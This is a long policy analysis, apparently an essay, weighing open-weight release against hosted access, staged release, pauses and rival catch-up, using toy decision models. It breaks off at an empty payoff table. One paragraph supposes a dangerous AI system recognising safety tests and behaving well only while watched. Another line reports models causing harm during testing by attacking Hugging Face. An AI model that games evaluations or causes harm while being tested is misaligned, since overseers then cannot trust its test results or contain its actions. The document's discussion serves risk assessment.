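Some harms may not show up in any test. Two economic models with opposite emphases address whether this favours caution or speed.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that speeds up growth but might cause a disaster, after which society may be unable to stop using it in some industries. In their model, society learns about the danger over time, and adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up as people become more confident that the technology is safe.

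*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) shows that this conclusion depends on how society learns about harms. If people discover harms only through real use, slower adoption also slows learning. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it after finding a problem.

In the two-period example, suppose that only use can reveal whether the model is dangerous. Waiting then teaches the developer nothing and is worth 0, so publishing now is better, at 6. But the developer could instead offer the model through a hosted service that it can shut down. Suppose that the service brings the same benefit as published weights, that the loss of 70 falls equally on the two periods, and that the danger becomes clear by the end of the first. The developer would then stop after one period if the model is dangerous,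 and the expected value is

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (10 − 35) = 11

The ability to stop is worth 5 units. Hosted access remains better than publishing the weights as long as it provides at least 72% of the benefit that publishing would.

Gans's argument therefore supports hosted access much more than open weights, because a developer learns less from use once it has published the weights. It then has to rely on indirect signs. Tse and colleagues say these include abuse of similar hosted models, altered versions that people post publicly, and incident reports that companies share.

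Experience with one release can still guide the next. A developer could publish a weaker model and see what people do with it before publishing a stronger one. Özcan and colleagues warn against reading much into the absence of catastrophic misuse so far, since capabilities are advancing quickly. That absence is reasonable evidence about models already in wide use, but weak evidence about much more capable ones. Tse and colleagues also point out that small risks from successive releases can add up.

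### Bostrom's model with safety tests

Bostrom's testing model applies the same idea to the launch of superintelligence. When the system is first ready, its probability of causing a catastrophe is unknown, and is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time the risk falls by another fifth, the developers run a new test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. For example, a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

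After each test, the decision-maker updates the estimate with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the risk levels that made the result likely. The average risk starts at 50%. One pass lowers the estimate to about 20% and a second to about 12%, whereas one failure raises it from 50% to about 80%. These figures leave out the effect of safety work between tests. The tests are good at identifying very risky systems but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time.

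A single test can help considerably. In the basic timing model, the risk falls 10% a year. Without a test, someone facing an average risk of 50% should wait 9.4 years, which gives a life expectancy of about 910 years. With one of Bostrom's tests at the start, the best wait is about six months after a pass and about 14 years after a failure. The two results are equally likely, and the average life expectancy across them is about 970 years. The test adds about 60 years without making the system safer, because it shows when a long wait is worthwhile.

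In the full model, where tests continue as safety work goes on, the best policy usually leads to a short wait. If the system's initial risk is low, the launch typically comes within a year or two. Compared with choosing the best launch date in advance, using test results to decide when to launch sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The percentage gains are small, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and rather insensitive. He adds that real tests could also show researchers what to work on next. But the gains depend on decision-makers being willing and able to respond to the results.

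Publishing weights is a similar problem because it is also a single, irreversible step. However, the model assumes that a test result depends only on how dangerous the system is and on chance. If a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a long run of passes is much weaker evidence of safety. With open weights, testers also need to consider versions of the system that do not exist yet. For both reasons, a developer should require stronger evidence before publishing than the model implies.

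### What a pause cannot undo

A pause also has irreversible harms, above all the deaths of people whom advanced AI might have saved. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. His basic timing model uses 2.5% a year because it gives everyone the same death rate throughout life. Actual death rates are low for the young and rise steeply with age, so the model overstates deaths during a short pause about threefold.

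This means short pauses reduce life expectancy by less than the earlier figures imply. With a risk of 5% today, another year of safety work added 7 years to life expectancy, while the deaths during that year subtracted about 32. At the actual death rate, they would subtract only about 9. Launching at once is still slightly better, but a little more safety progress would reverse the result.

Withholding one model's weights leads to far fewer deaths than delaying superintelligence. Medical researchers can still use the model through hosted access, so the only deaths that count against withholding the weights are those that open weights would have prevented but hosted access would not.

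Pausing can also use up the opportunity to pause later. Bostrom notes that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would do more good. Warnings can lose credibility in the same way if nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows. Someone who expects the most dangerous systems to arrive in three years therefore has a reason to save public support for a pause until then. But a short early pause could give governments practice in checking that laboratories have stopped.

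The most serious irreversible cost would be a temporary pause that turns into a permanent ban. In the two-period example with perfect tests, waiting is worth less than publishing now if the wait has more than a one in four chance of becoming permanent.

A pause could prove hard to lift. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, observe that regulation tends to be slower and harder to change than people expect. Some past moratoriums did end. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the restriction in 2017 when it introduced a new review process. The international moratorium on commercial whaling, by contrast, took effect in the mid-1980s with a review due by 1990, and it is still in force. In 1994, the International Whaling Commission accepted a scientific method for setting sustainable catch limits but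 did not put it into practice, because by then many member countries opposed commercial whaling in principle.

These two cases fit Bostrom's view that a moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it grows out of a political movement against AI. Two cases are too few to estimate the probability that a moratorium will last too long.

The risk of a pause becoming permanent is also much greater for an international prohibition than for a pause by one company or country, since Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance of a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development in the near future. A call for a pause today therefore probably has a low chance of leading to a permanent ban. But if governments did agree on an enforceable global ban, it could easily last for decades.

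How bad a long ban would be depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, a 50-year ban is nearly as bad as a permanent one, because in Bostrom's basic model fewer than a third of the people now alive would survive to see it end. On the impersonal view, only a ban that lasts for roughly the rest of history is a catastrophe, and that seems much less likely, because every later generation could reverse it. Some defenders of long pauses add that other technologies, such as human enhancement, could eventually provide many of the same benefits as AI.

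### Releasing in stages

A developer can let trusted testers use a model first, then offer hosted access, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Z.AI says it released GLM-5.3 roughly in this order.

Tse and colleagues turn this approach into a rule with three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even after hostile users have altered the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should choose a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, it should suspend the release and evaluate the model again. If the developer discovers that a model belongs in the red zone only after publishing its weights, the only remaining measures, such as stronger defences against the harm, are outside its control.

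The early stages are valuable mainly for what the developer learns from them. In Tewari's model, a company can run a limited pilot before it commits to a full system, and the pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. But Tewari warns that starting small helps only if the lessons carry over to the full system. This is a difficulty for staged release. Hosted access shows what ordinary users want and how some of them try to misuse the model, but it shows much less about what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the developer also needs testers who can alter the weights.

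Some forms of limited access are harder to reverse than others. If researchers work with the weights on the developer's own machines, the developer can revoke their access at any time. If they download the weights, a single leak makes a restricted release public. Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was circulating online within about a week. Controlled downloads should therefore count as partly irreversible, and a leak becomes more likely as more people receive a copy.

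Researchers are also trying to make publication less final. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to confine certain dangerous capabilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could withhold while publishing the rest. The developer could then decide later whether to release those parts, but researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale. Researchers have also proposed encrypting the weights so that a model runs only with an authorised key, which might let a developer cut off use later. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a frontier model.

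### Pausing only when tests show danger

A conditional pause is the development counterpart of staged release. Developers or governments agree in advance on a warning sign, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Development continues until a model shows that sign, and then stops until the developer can demonstrate adequate safeguards.

A conditional pause, which happens only if tests find a danger, avoids the losses from unnecessary pauses. Suppose that the next model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, that continuing regardless would then cause a loss of 70, and that a pause prevents this loss but causes a loss of 10 itself. Compared with never pausing, an unconditional pause is worth 0.2 × 70 − 10 = 4. If the tests catch a share d of dangerous models and raise no false alarms, a conditional pause is worth 0.2 × d × (70 − 10) =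 12d, so it is better than the unconditional pause if the tests catch more than a third of dangerous models. The required share is much lower than five-sixths because testing here does not delay the benefits of a safe model.

A conditional pause also comes later, when researchers have more capable models to study. It may be easier to agree on because no one has to stop yet. People who disagree about whether today's models are dangerous could still agree to stop if a model passes a particular test.

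A pause triggered by a test may come too late. The calculation assumes that developers can train and test the next model safely and stop before any harm occurs. If the model can cause serious harm during testing, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face, some of the loss comes before the pause. Developers can also design around a test or dispute whether a model has passed it. Setting the trigger well below the dangerous level leaves room for these errors but leads to more unnecessary pauses. An unconditional pause is simpler and harder to evade, and is the better choice for someone who believes the tests would miss most dangerous models.

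### Building the capacity to act later

Conditional rules are of little use if the government cannot tell when a model has met the condition. Winter and Bullock therefore propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend almost without limit on being ready to regulate if it becomes necessary. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years. A government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably miss the best time to act.

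Many of their proposals are about information. They want developers to report test results and security measures to the government, independent auditors to check what companies claim, and the law to protect employees who report serious dangers. A US rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required such reports, which they estimate would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months.

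They also want rules that regulators can change quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another one to cover such a model, whereas an agency could have updated its definition much sooner.

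Winter and Bullock argue that public spending on this capacity would be worthwhile even with a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because the stakes are so high. That follows if the other 5% brings a large enough benefit and the new powers do no harm. The second condition is questionable, because a government with the staff and legal authority to stop AI development is also more likely to stop it unnecessarily. Their own point about sticky regulation makes this worry more serious. They reply that an unprepared government would probably act more harshly in an emergency than a well-informed one. This seems plausible, especially if the new powers are mainly for gathering information, but it is a political prediction for which they have no direct evidence.

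Preparation alone also does not keep every option open. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model while the government is still hiring inspectors, they will arrive too late to prevent the release. Someone who accepts the case for radical optionality therefore has a reason to support at least a short testing period before the most capable models become public, even if they do not support a pause in development.

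### When staged release beats both

The two-period example can show when it is best to release a model in stages. Suppose that in the first period the developer gives limited access to vetted users. This brings 4 units of benefit instead of 10, and if the model is dangerous it causes a loss of 5, because some misuse still occurs. In the second period, the developer publishes the weights if the model has passed its tests. With a 0.2 probability of danger, the first stage adds 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 units to the value of waiting:

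| Share of dangerous models the tests catch | Publish now | Wait, then publish if the model passes | Limited access, then publish if the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 70% | 6 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 90% | 6 | 6.8 | 9.8 |

Staged release is better than publishing now if the tests catch more than 58% of dangerous models, while waiting without giving anyone access is better only if they catch more than 83%. The difference could be larger in practice because vetted users may find dangers that the developer's tests miss.

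The best choice also depends on the initial probability that the model is dangerous. With tests that catch 90% of dangerous models, the developer should publish immediately if that probability is below about 12%, because waiting would lose more benefit in the first period than the harm it would avoid. Between 12% and about 62%, staged release is best. From there to 80%, limited access is still worthwhile, but the developer should not publish the weights even if the model passes, because a model that passes is still too likely to be dangerous. Above 80%, even limited access does more harm than good.

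These ranges would shift with different benefits and losses, but their order would usually stay the same. Open release suits models that are very likely to be safe, and complete withholding suits those that are dangerous even when only vetted users have access. For models in between, staged release is better than either, provided that the developer learns something from the early stages, the weights do not leak, and nobody else publishes an equally capable model first.

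## Open-source catch-up

A developer that withholds its weights keeps a capability from the public only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. By most recent measurements, that takes two to seven months. Anyone weighing a release should therefore compare it with the usual alternative, in which people can download an equally capable model from another developer a little later.

### Marginal risk

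Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the risk that exists without open models, examines the existing defences, presents evidence of the risk that published weights add, judges how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

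Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and threats to biosecurity, and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Some studies appeared to disagree only because they covered different steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions. The survey dates from early 2024, when open models were far weaker, but Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still fail to compare open models systematically with what people can already use, which leaves the size of the marginal risk uncertain.

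When Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, Ergo scored 323 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337 and had been free to download since November 4 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). If the index is a fair guide to dangerous abilities, Ergo's release gave attackers very little they did not already have. It also gave honest users less than it would have a month earlier. They mainly gained a wider choice of supplier, which matters to some of them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that many Americans are uneasy about models from companies subject to Beijing's laws and content rules.

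The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases can add up without any single release being to blame. If a regulator allows any release that adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, twenty releases that each add 0.05 points will together raise that probability by a full point. All twenty will pass because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next.

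Judging releases by their marginal risk can also excuse every developer at once. If two laboratories have equally dangerous models and each will publish regardless of what the other does, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk. Yet the public gets a dangerous model that it would not have had if both had held back. This worry is realistic because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

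These objections are strongest against regulation that uses marginal risk as its only test. A government can measure the total risk from all releases since a fixed date and set a limit on it. Tse and colleagues similarly advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release. But a single developer controls only its own weights, so its expected utility calculation should still use the marginal effect.

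### How a rival changes the value of waiting

In the two-period example, publishing at once was worth 6 units, and waiting one period for a perfect test was worth 8. Now suppose that with probability c, which depends on other developers' decisions, someone else publishes an equally capable and equally risky model after the first period, before anyone has learned anything. The second period then brings 10 units of benefit and an expected loss of 0.2 × 70 = 14, so waiting turns out to be worth −4. The average over both cases is

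(1 − c) × 8 + c × (−4) = 8 − 12c

This is more than 6 only if c is below one-sixth.

Waiting looks better if defenders can use the extra period. If they halve the harm, the expected loss after a rival's release is 7 instead of 14, and waiting is worth 8 − 5c. The limit on c then rises to 40%:

| Share of the harm that preparation removes | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if c is below |
|---|---|---|
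| None | 8 − 12c | 17% |
| A quarter | 8 − 8.5c | 24% |
| Half | 8 − 5c | 40% |
| Five-sevenths | 8 − 2c | 100% |

If a rival's release is certain and preparation achieves nothing, the expected loss is 14 whether the developer pauses or publishes. Publishing now is then better by 10 units, the benefit of having the weights one period earlier. Pausing is better only if preparation removes more than 10/14, or five-sevenths, of the harm.

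Imperfect tests make the limit stricter. If the tests catch a share d of dangerous models and preparation does not help, waiting is better only if d × (1 − c) is more than five-sixths. If the tests catch 90%, c has to be below about 7%.

However, these limits apply to a wait that uses up half of the model's useful life. If a perfect test takes only a tenth of it, waiting is worth 14.4 − 10.4c, which is more than 6 as long as c is below 81%. A rival is also less likely to appear during a short wait. Suppose the model will be useful for ten months and rivals catch up at random after four months on average. The chance of this happening during a month of testing is about 22%, so waiting is worth about 12, twice as much as publishing now. Catch-up is therefore a poor reason to skip a month of testing, though it is a good reason not to withhold a model for a year.

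How much defenders can do with a few months depends on the threat. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. This makes sense for software, where those models can help find and fix flaws. It is much less plausible for biology, if Amodei is right that a defence against an engineered virus would take years.

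Even in cybersecurity, a few months may not be enough. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received the updates, so a patch can show attackers where a flaw is before it protects anyone. In the same month, companies disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks people are now working faster to patch the internet, but expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

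### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by three months on average. From January to late May 2026, they trailed by four months.

For each day of the later period, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. This test is lenient, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.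 The two models could count as level under the lenient test because their uncertainty ranges overlap so much, but not under the strict one.

Raschka instead measures the lag on the day an open model's weights become public, counting back to the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. The lag is smallest on release day and grows daily until a better open model replaces the current one. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the highest-scoring open model, but it was 93 days behind.

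Government testers have found somewhat longer lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 from February in cyber ability. On AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind, while open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. The safety research firm Lyptus put the lag in offensive cyber skills at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The latest cyber estimate, from October 2026, is six to seven months for GLM-5.3, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

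| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict test) |
| Raschka | General ability of five leading models at launch | 2 to 6 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability, models from 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
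| AISI | Cyber ability, two models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Offensive cyber ability | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These methods differ too much to show whether the lag has grown or shrunk during 2026, though it has probably shrunk over a longer period. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a machine-learning test. But estimates of the past lag also depend on the measure, since Epoch's average lag of three months covers part of the same period.

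Most of the known errors make open models' lag look too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though faults at the companies that host open models may artificially lower the private scores.

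CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Part of the wider gap on the private test may arise because that test is harder, which leaves more room for strong models to outscore weaker ones.

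Measured lags can also be too short because they leave out the time a developer keeps a model private. If a laboratory tests a finished model internally for three months before offering it to customers, and an open equivalent appears four months after that, the laboratory has had the capability for seven months. A developer deciding whether to release its weights may therefore have more time than the measured lag suggests.

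The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November 2026 that Chinese models might fall nine months behind because they were losing access to advanced chips and American models' outputs. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag in early December does not fit that forecast, but its weights had come out only a month earlier, so the new restrictions may not have affected it much.

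### Would a frontier pause slow the followers?

The measured lags come from a period when the leading developers kept advancing. If they all stopped, the companies behind them might continue at the same speed and take the lead, or they might slow down because some of their progress depends on copying the leaders. The value of a long pause depends heavily on which would happen.

The most direct form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a mid-sized open model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers to practice problems, brought it to 47% on a mathematics competition, while training on R1's answers brought it to 73%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the frontier may still require stronger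 base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

There is also some evidence that developers distil their rivals' models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, so distillation from Anthropic's models probably mattered much less to DeepSeek than to the other two. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, and Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. But according to the Manhattan Institute, fear of distillation is one reason why the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models.

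In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model "somewhat distilled" and at least four months behind the frontier overall; his best guess was six. He thought it was closer to the frontier in post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, than in pre-training, where the model first learns from huge amounts of text. This pattern fits distillation, because training on a rival model's answers helps most in post-training. It also fits a company with good researchers and few chips, since pre-training takes an enormous amount of computing power.

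Followers use less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 nearly six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute, although Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Distillation could account for some of this saving, as could published research, better methods that everyone discovers over time, and extra effort to score well on benchmarks.

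Followers developed some of the better methods themselves. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot found a new way to connect a model's layers that matched a standard design with 20% less training compute. One such improvement explains little of an eightfold saving, but it shows that a follower can make progress without a leader showing it how.

Followers also learn from the leaders without copying any answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before it answers, and hid its full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published R1 four months later. R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, but DeepSeek had found a method that worked. A follower that knows an approach works can avoid using scarce computing power on approaches that fail. A pause would stop new demonstrations of this kind, but followers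 could still learn from the earlier ones.

A shortage of chips would slow followers whether or not the leaders paused. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.AI delayed releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting computing power in Asia to Chinese companies. DeepSeek is moving to Chinese chips made by Huawei. Someone who wants a pause to slow the whole field might therefore put more hope in chip controls than in the followers' dependence on American models.

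A rough calculation shows when dependence matters. Suppose that followers are four months behind and that they can cover those four months at their usual speed, because the leaders have already shown the way and customers can still use the leaders' hosted models. After that, followers advance at a fraction r of their usual speed. At the end of a pause of T months, they are r × (T − 4) months of progress past the old frontier:

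| Length of the pause | Followers keep full speed | Followers slow to half speed | Followers slow to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month behind | 1 month behind | 1 month behind |
| 12 months | 8 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| 36 months | 32 months ahead | 16 months ahead | 3 months ahead |

How much followers depend on the leaders doesn't matter if a pause is shorter than the lag, because the followers wouldn't have time to catch up, but it matters a great deal for a three-year pause. Nobody has measured r, because the leaders have never all stopped for long enough. The evidence suggests a value between the extremes. Followers do enough of their own research to keep advancing, but they would advance more slowly without stronger models whose answers they can learn from and without the leaders demonstrating what works.

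Publishing frontier weights speeds up followers, because they could train the leader's model further instead of starting from their own. This would help them more than collecting the model's answers one at a time. A leader that publishes because others will soon catch up is therefore likely to make them catch up sooner next time.

### Do equal scores mean equal danger?

The catch-up argument assumes that the rival's model is as dangerous as the one a developer withholds. General benchmarks are a poor measure of that danger. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding comparison. Yet UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the most recent frontier models in cyber ability.

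Models that score the same on a popular test can differ in how much they would help an attacker. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, Opus 4.8 completed 38% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 57%. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.8's weights on the grounds that GLM-5.2 already matched it in science, it would have given attackers a considerably better tool than GLM-5.2.

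A developer relying on the gap in general ability can also overestimate how long it has before a rival publishes a model with equivalent cyber skills. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in cyber ability.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers tried publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Because downloaders can remove even the refusals that work, an open model is more dangerous than a hosted one with equal ability and good safeguards. A developer estimating what attackers could do without its release therefore can't count a closed model as equivalent to an open one with the same score.

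Few attackers can run the largest open models on their own machines at first. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. The danger may therefore arrive in two stages, with well-funded attackers able to run an equivalent model after about half a year and people with a good home computer able to do so some months later. The second date matters more to a developer worried mainly about amateurs.

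### What catch-up leaves to decide

In the two-period example, publishing is attractive when a rival is certain to publish, because the loss happens only once and is just as large in either period. Publishing early then brings the harm forward without adding to it. But many harms grow with each month that a dangerous model is available, because more people have time to misuse it, so publishing earlier adds to the total harm.

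The next table compares publishing now with holding back, for the original model and for one that is twice as likely to be dangerous. It leaves out testing and preparation. Holding back means never publishing if there is no rival; otherwise it means waiting until the rival publishes an equivalent model one period later.

| | 20% chance of danger: publish now | 20%: hold back | 40% chance of danger: publish now | 40%: hold back |
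|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 6 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Certain rival, loss happens once | 6 | −4 | −8 | −18 |
| Certain rival, loss spread evenly over time | 6 | 3 | −8 | −4 |

If the loss happens once and a rival is certain to catch up, it is better to publish even the more dangerous model. If the loss builds up over time, the rival halves the stakes but changes neither decision. The advantage of publishing the safer model falls from 6 to 3, and the advantage of withholding the more dangerous one falls from 8 to 4. With a two-year useful life and a four-month lag, these advantages would shrink to 1 and about 1.3.

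Real harms are probably a mixture of one-time losses and risks that accumulate while a model is available. The first attackers to use a new model might exploit most of the vulnerable systems within weeks, which is close to a one-time loss. An engineered pandemic is closer to the second kind, because it requires someone with the motive, materials and skill, and such a person is more likely to turn up over a longer period.

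The limit on acceptable risk shrinks in the same way. A release that raised everyone's consumption by 1% for a year could justify an added extinction risk of about one in 30,000. If an equivalent open model would appear after four months anyway, the release adds only four months of benefit, and the limit drops to about one in 90,000. But if the risk builds up evenly over time, the release also adds only four months of risk. Catch-up then cuts both the limit and the added risk by two-thirds, so a release that was too risky without catch-up is still too risky with it.

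Catch-up similarly shortens the effective length of a pause by the leaders. If followers continue at full speed, they reach the next level of capability about four months after the leaders would have, so a longer pause doesn't further delay the dangers or benefits of that level. Four months of safety work at Bostrom's rate of 10% a year would lower a 50% risk only to about 48%, and about 21 million people would die of all causes during those months.

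Open-source catch-up therefore makes one developer's decision to release or withhold its weights matter less. It favors release only for someone who also believes that the rival's model would be just as dangerous, that the harm would be about the same whenever it came, and that defenders would make little use of the extra months.

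## How other developers and governments change the answer

In the two-period example, c is the probability that someone else publishes an equally capable model while the developer waits. It depends on decisions by other companies and governments, which can change, although the calculations above treated it as something a developer can estimate but not influence.

Suppose c is 50% if every company decides alone and 10% if they agree to hold back. Waiting is worth 8 − 12 × 0.5 = 2 units without the agreement and 8 − 12 × 0.1 = 6.8 units with it. Publishing is worth 6 units either way, so the developer should publish if there is no agreement and wait if there is one, although the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

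One developer can release its weights to the whole world without the others' agreement, but a pause holds only if every developer able to train a more capable model observes it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good. All ten mean well, but each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one releases its model. With three developers the chance would be 27%, and with twenty it would be 88%.

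Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose the release's true value is −12.8 units and each developer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, which gives each a 10% chance of a positive estimate. The average of the ten estimates will be close to the true value, but the highest will typically be around +2.6, which leads the developer who made it to publish.

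The paper's remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should give weight to the others' views before acting alone. If the ten developers voted and published only with at least six votes in favour, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000. A developer that can't organise a vote can still treat the others' restraint as evidence. Suppose that half of such releases are good, and that each developer judges correctly 90% of the time. A developer that favours release should then be 90% confident that it is right, but only 50% confident if one other developer disagrees, and 10% confident if two disagree.

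These figures assume that the developers make independent mistakes, which is unlikely because they read the same research and use many of the same tests. If all ten relied on one flawed test, they would all be wrong together. The chance of a harmful release would then be 10%, and a vote would not reduce it. The curse is therefore probably weaker than the 65% suggests, and voting is probably a less effective remedy than these figures imply.

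Conformity can also block good releases. If a release would be beneficial but each of the ten developers has only a 40% chance of recognising this, at least one will almost certainly publish when they act alone, whereas a vote would block the release 83% of the time. Companies that sell hosted access would also profit from voting against open weights, so an independent regulator would be a better judge than a developer's competitors.

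In the two-period example with a perfect test, waiting is better than publishing only if c is below one-sixth. If rivals decide independently, each must have less than about a 3.6% chance of publishing when there are five of them, or 1.8% when there are ten. Few developers could be that sure of their competitors. But if defenders can use the wait to halve the harm, the limit for five rivals rises to about 10% each, and if the test takes only a tenth of the model's useful life, it rises to 28%, so a short test can be worthwhile even when each rival is fairly likely to publish.

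The same arithmetic applies to a pause. If ten developers join a justified pause and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to leave it, there is a 65% chance that at least one leaves. The others can sometimes persuade a developer that left to rejoin, though it keeps whatever it trained in the meantime. A weight release is harder to reverse because nobody can persuade every downloader to delete the files. Releasing frontier weights also makes later pauses harder to maintain, because more groups then have a strong model they could train further.

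### When pausing is a prisoner's dilemma

Even a developer that correctly believes everyone would be better off pausing may have good reason to continue.

Consider two equally capable developers, A and B, that each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 60 units and there is no catastrophe. If one races alone and nothing goes wrong, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 50. Whenever anyone races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, which is worth −100 to both. All these values are invented. With p at 10%, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

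| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
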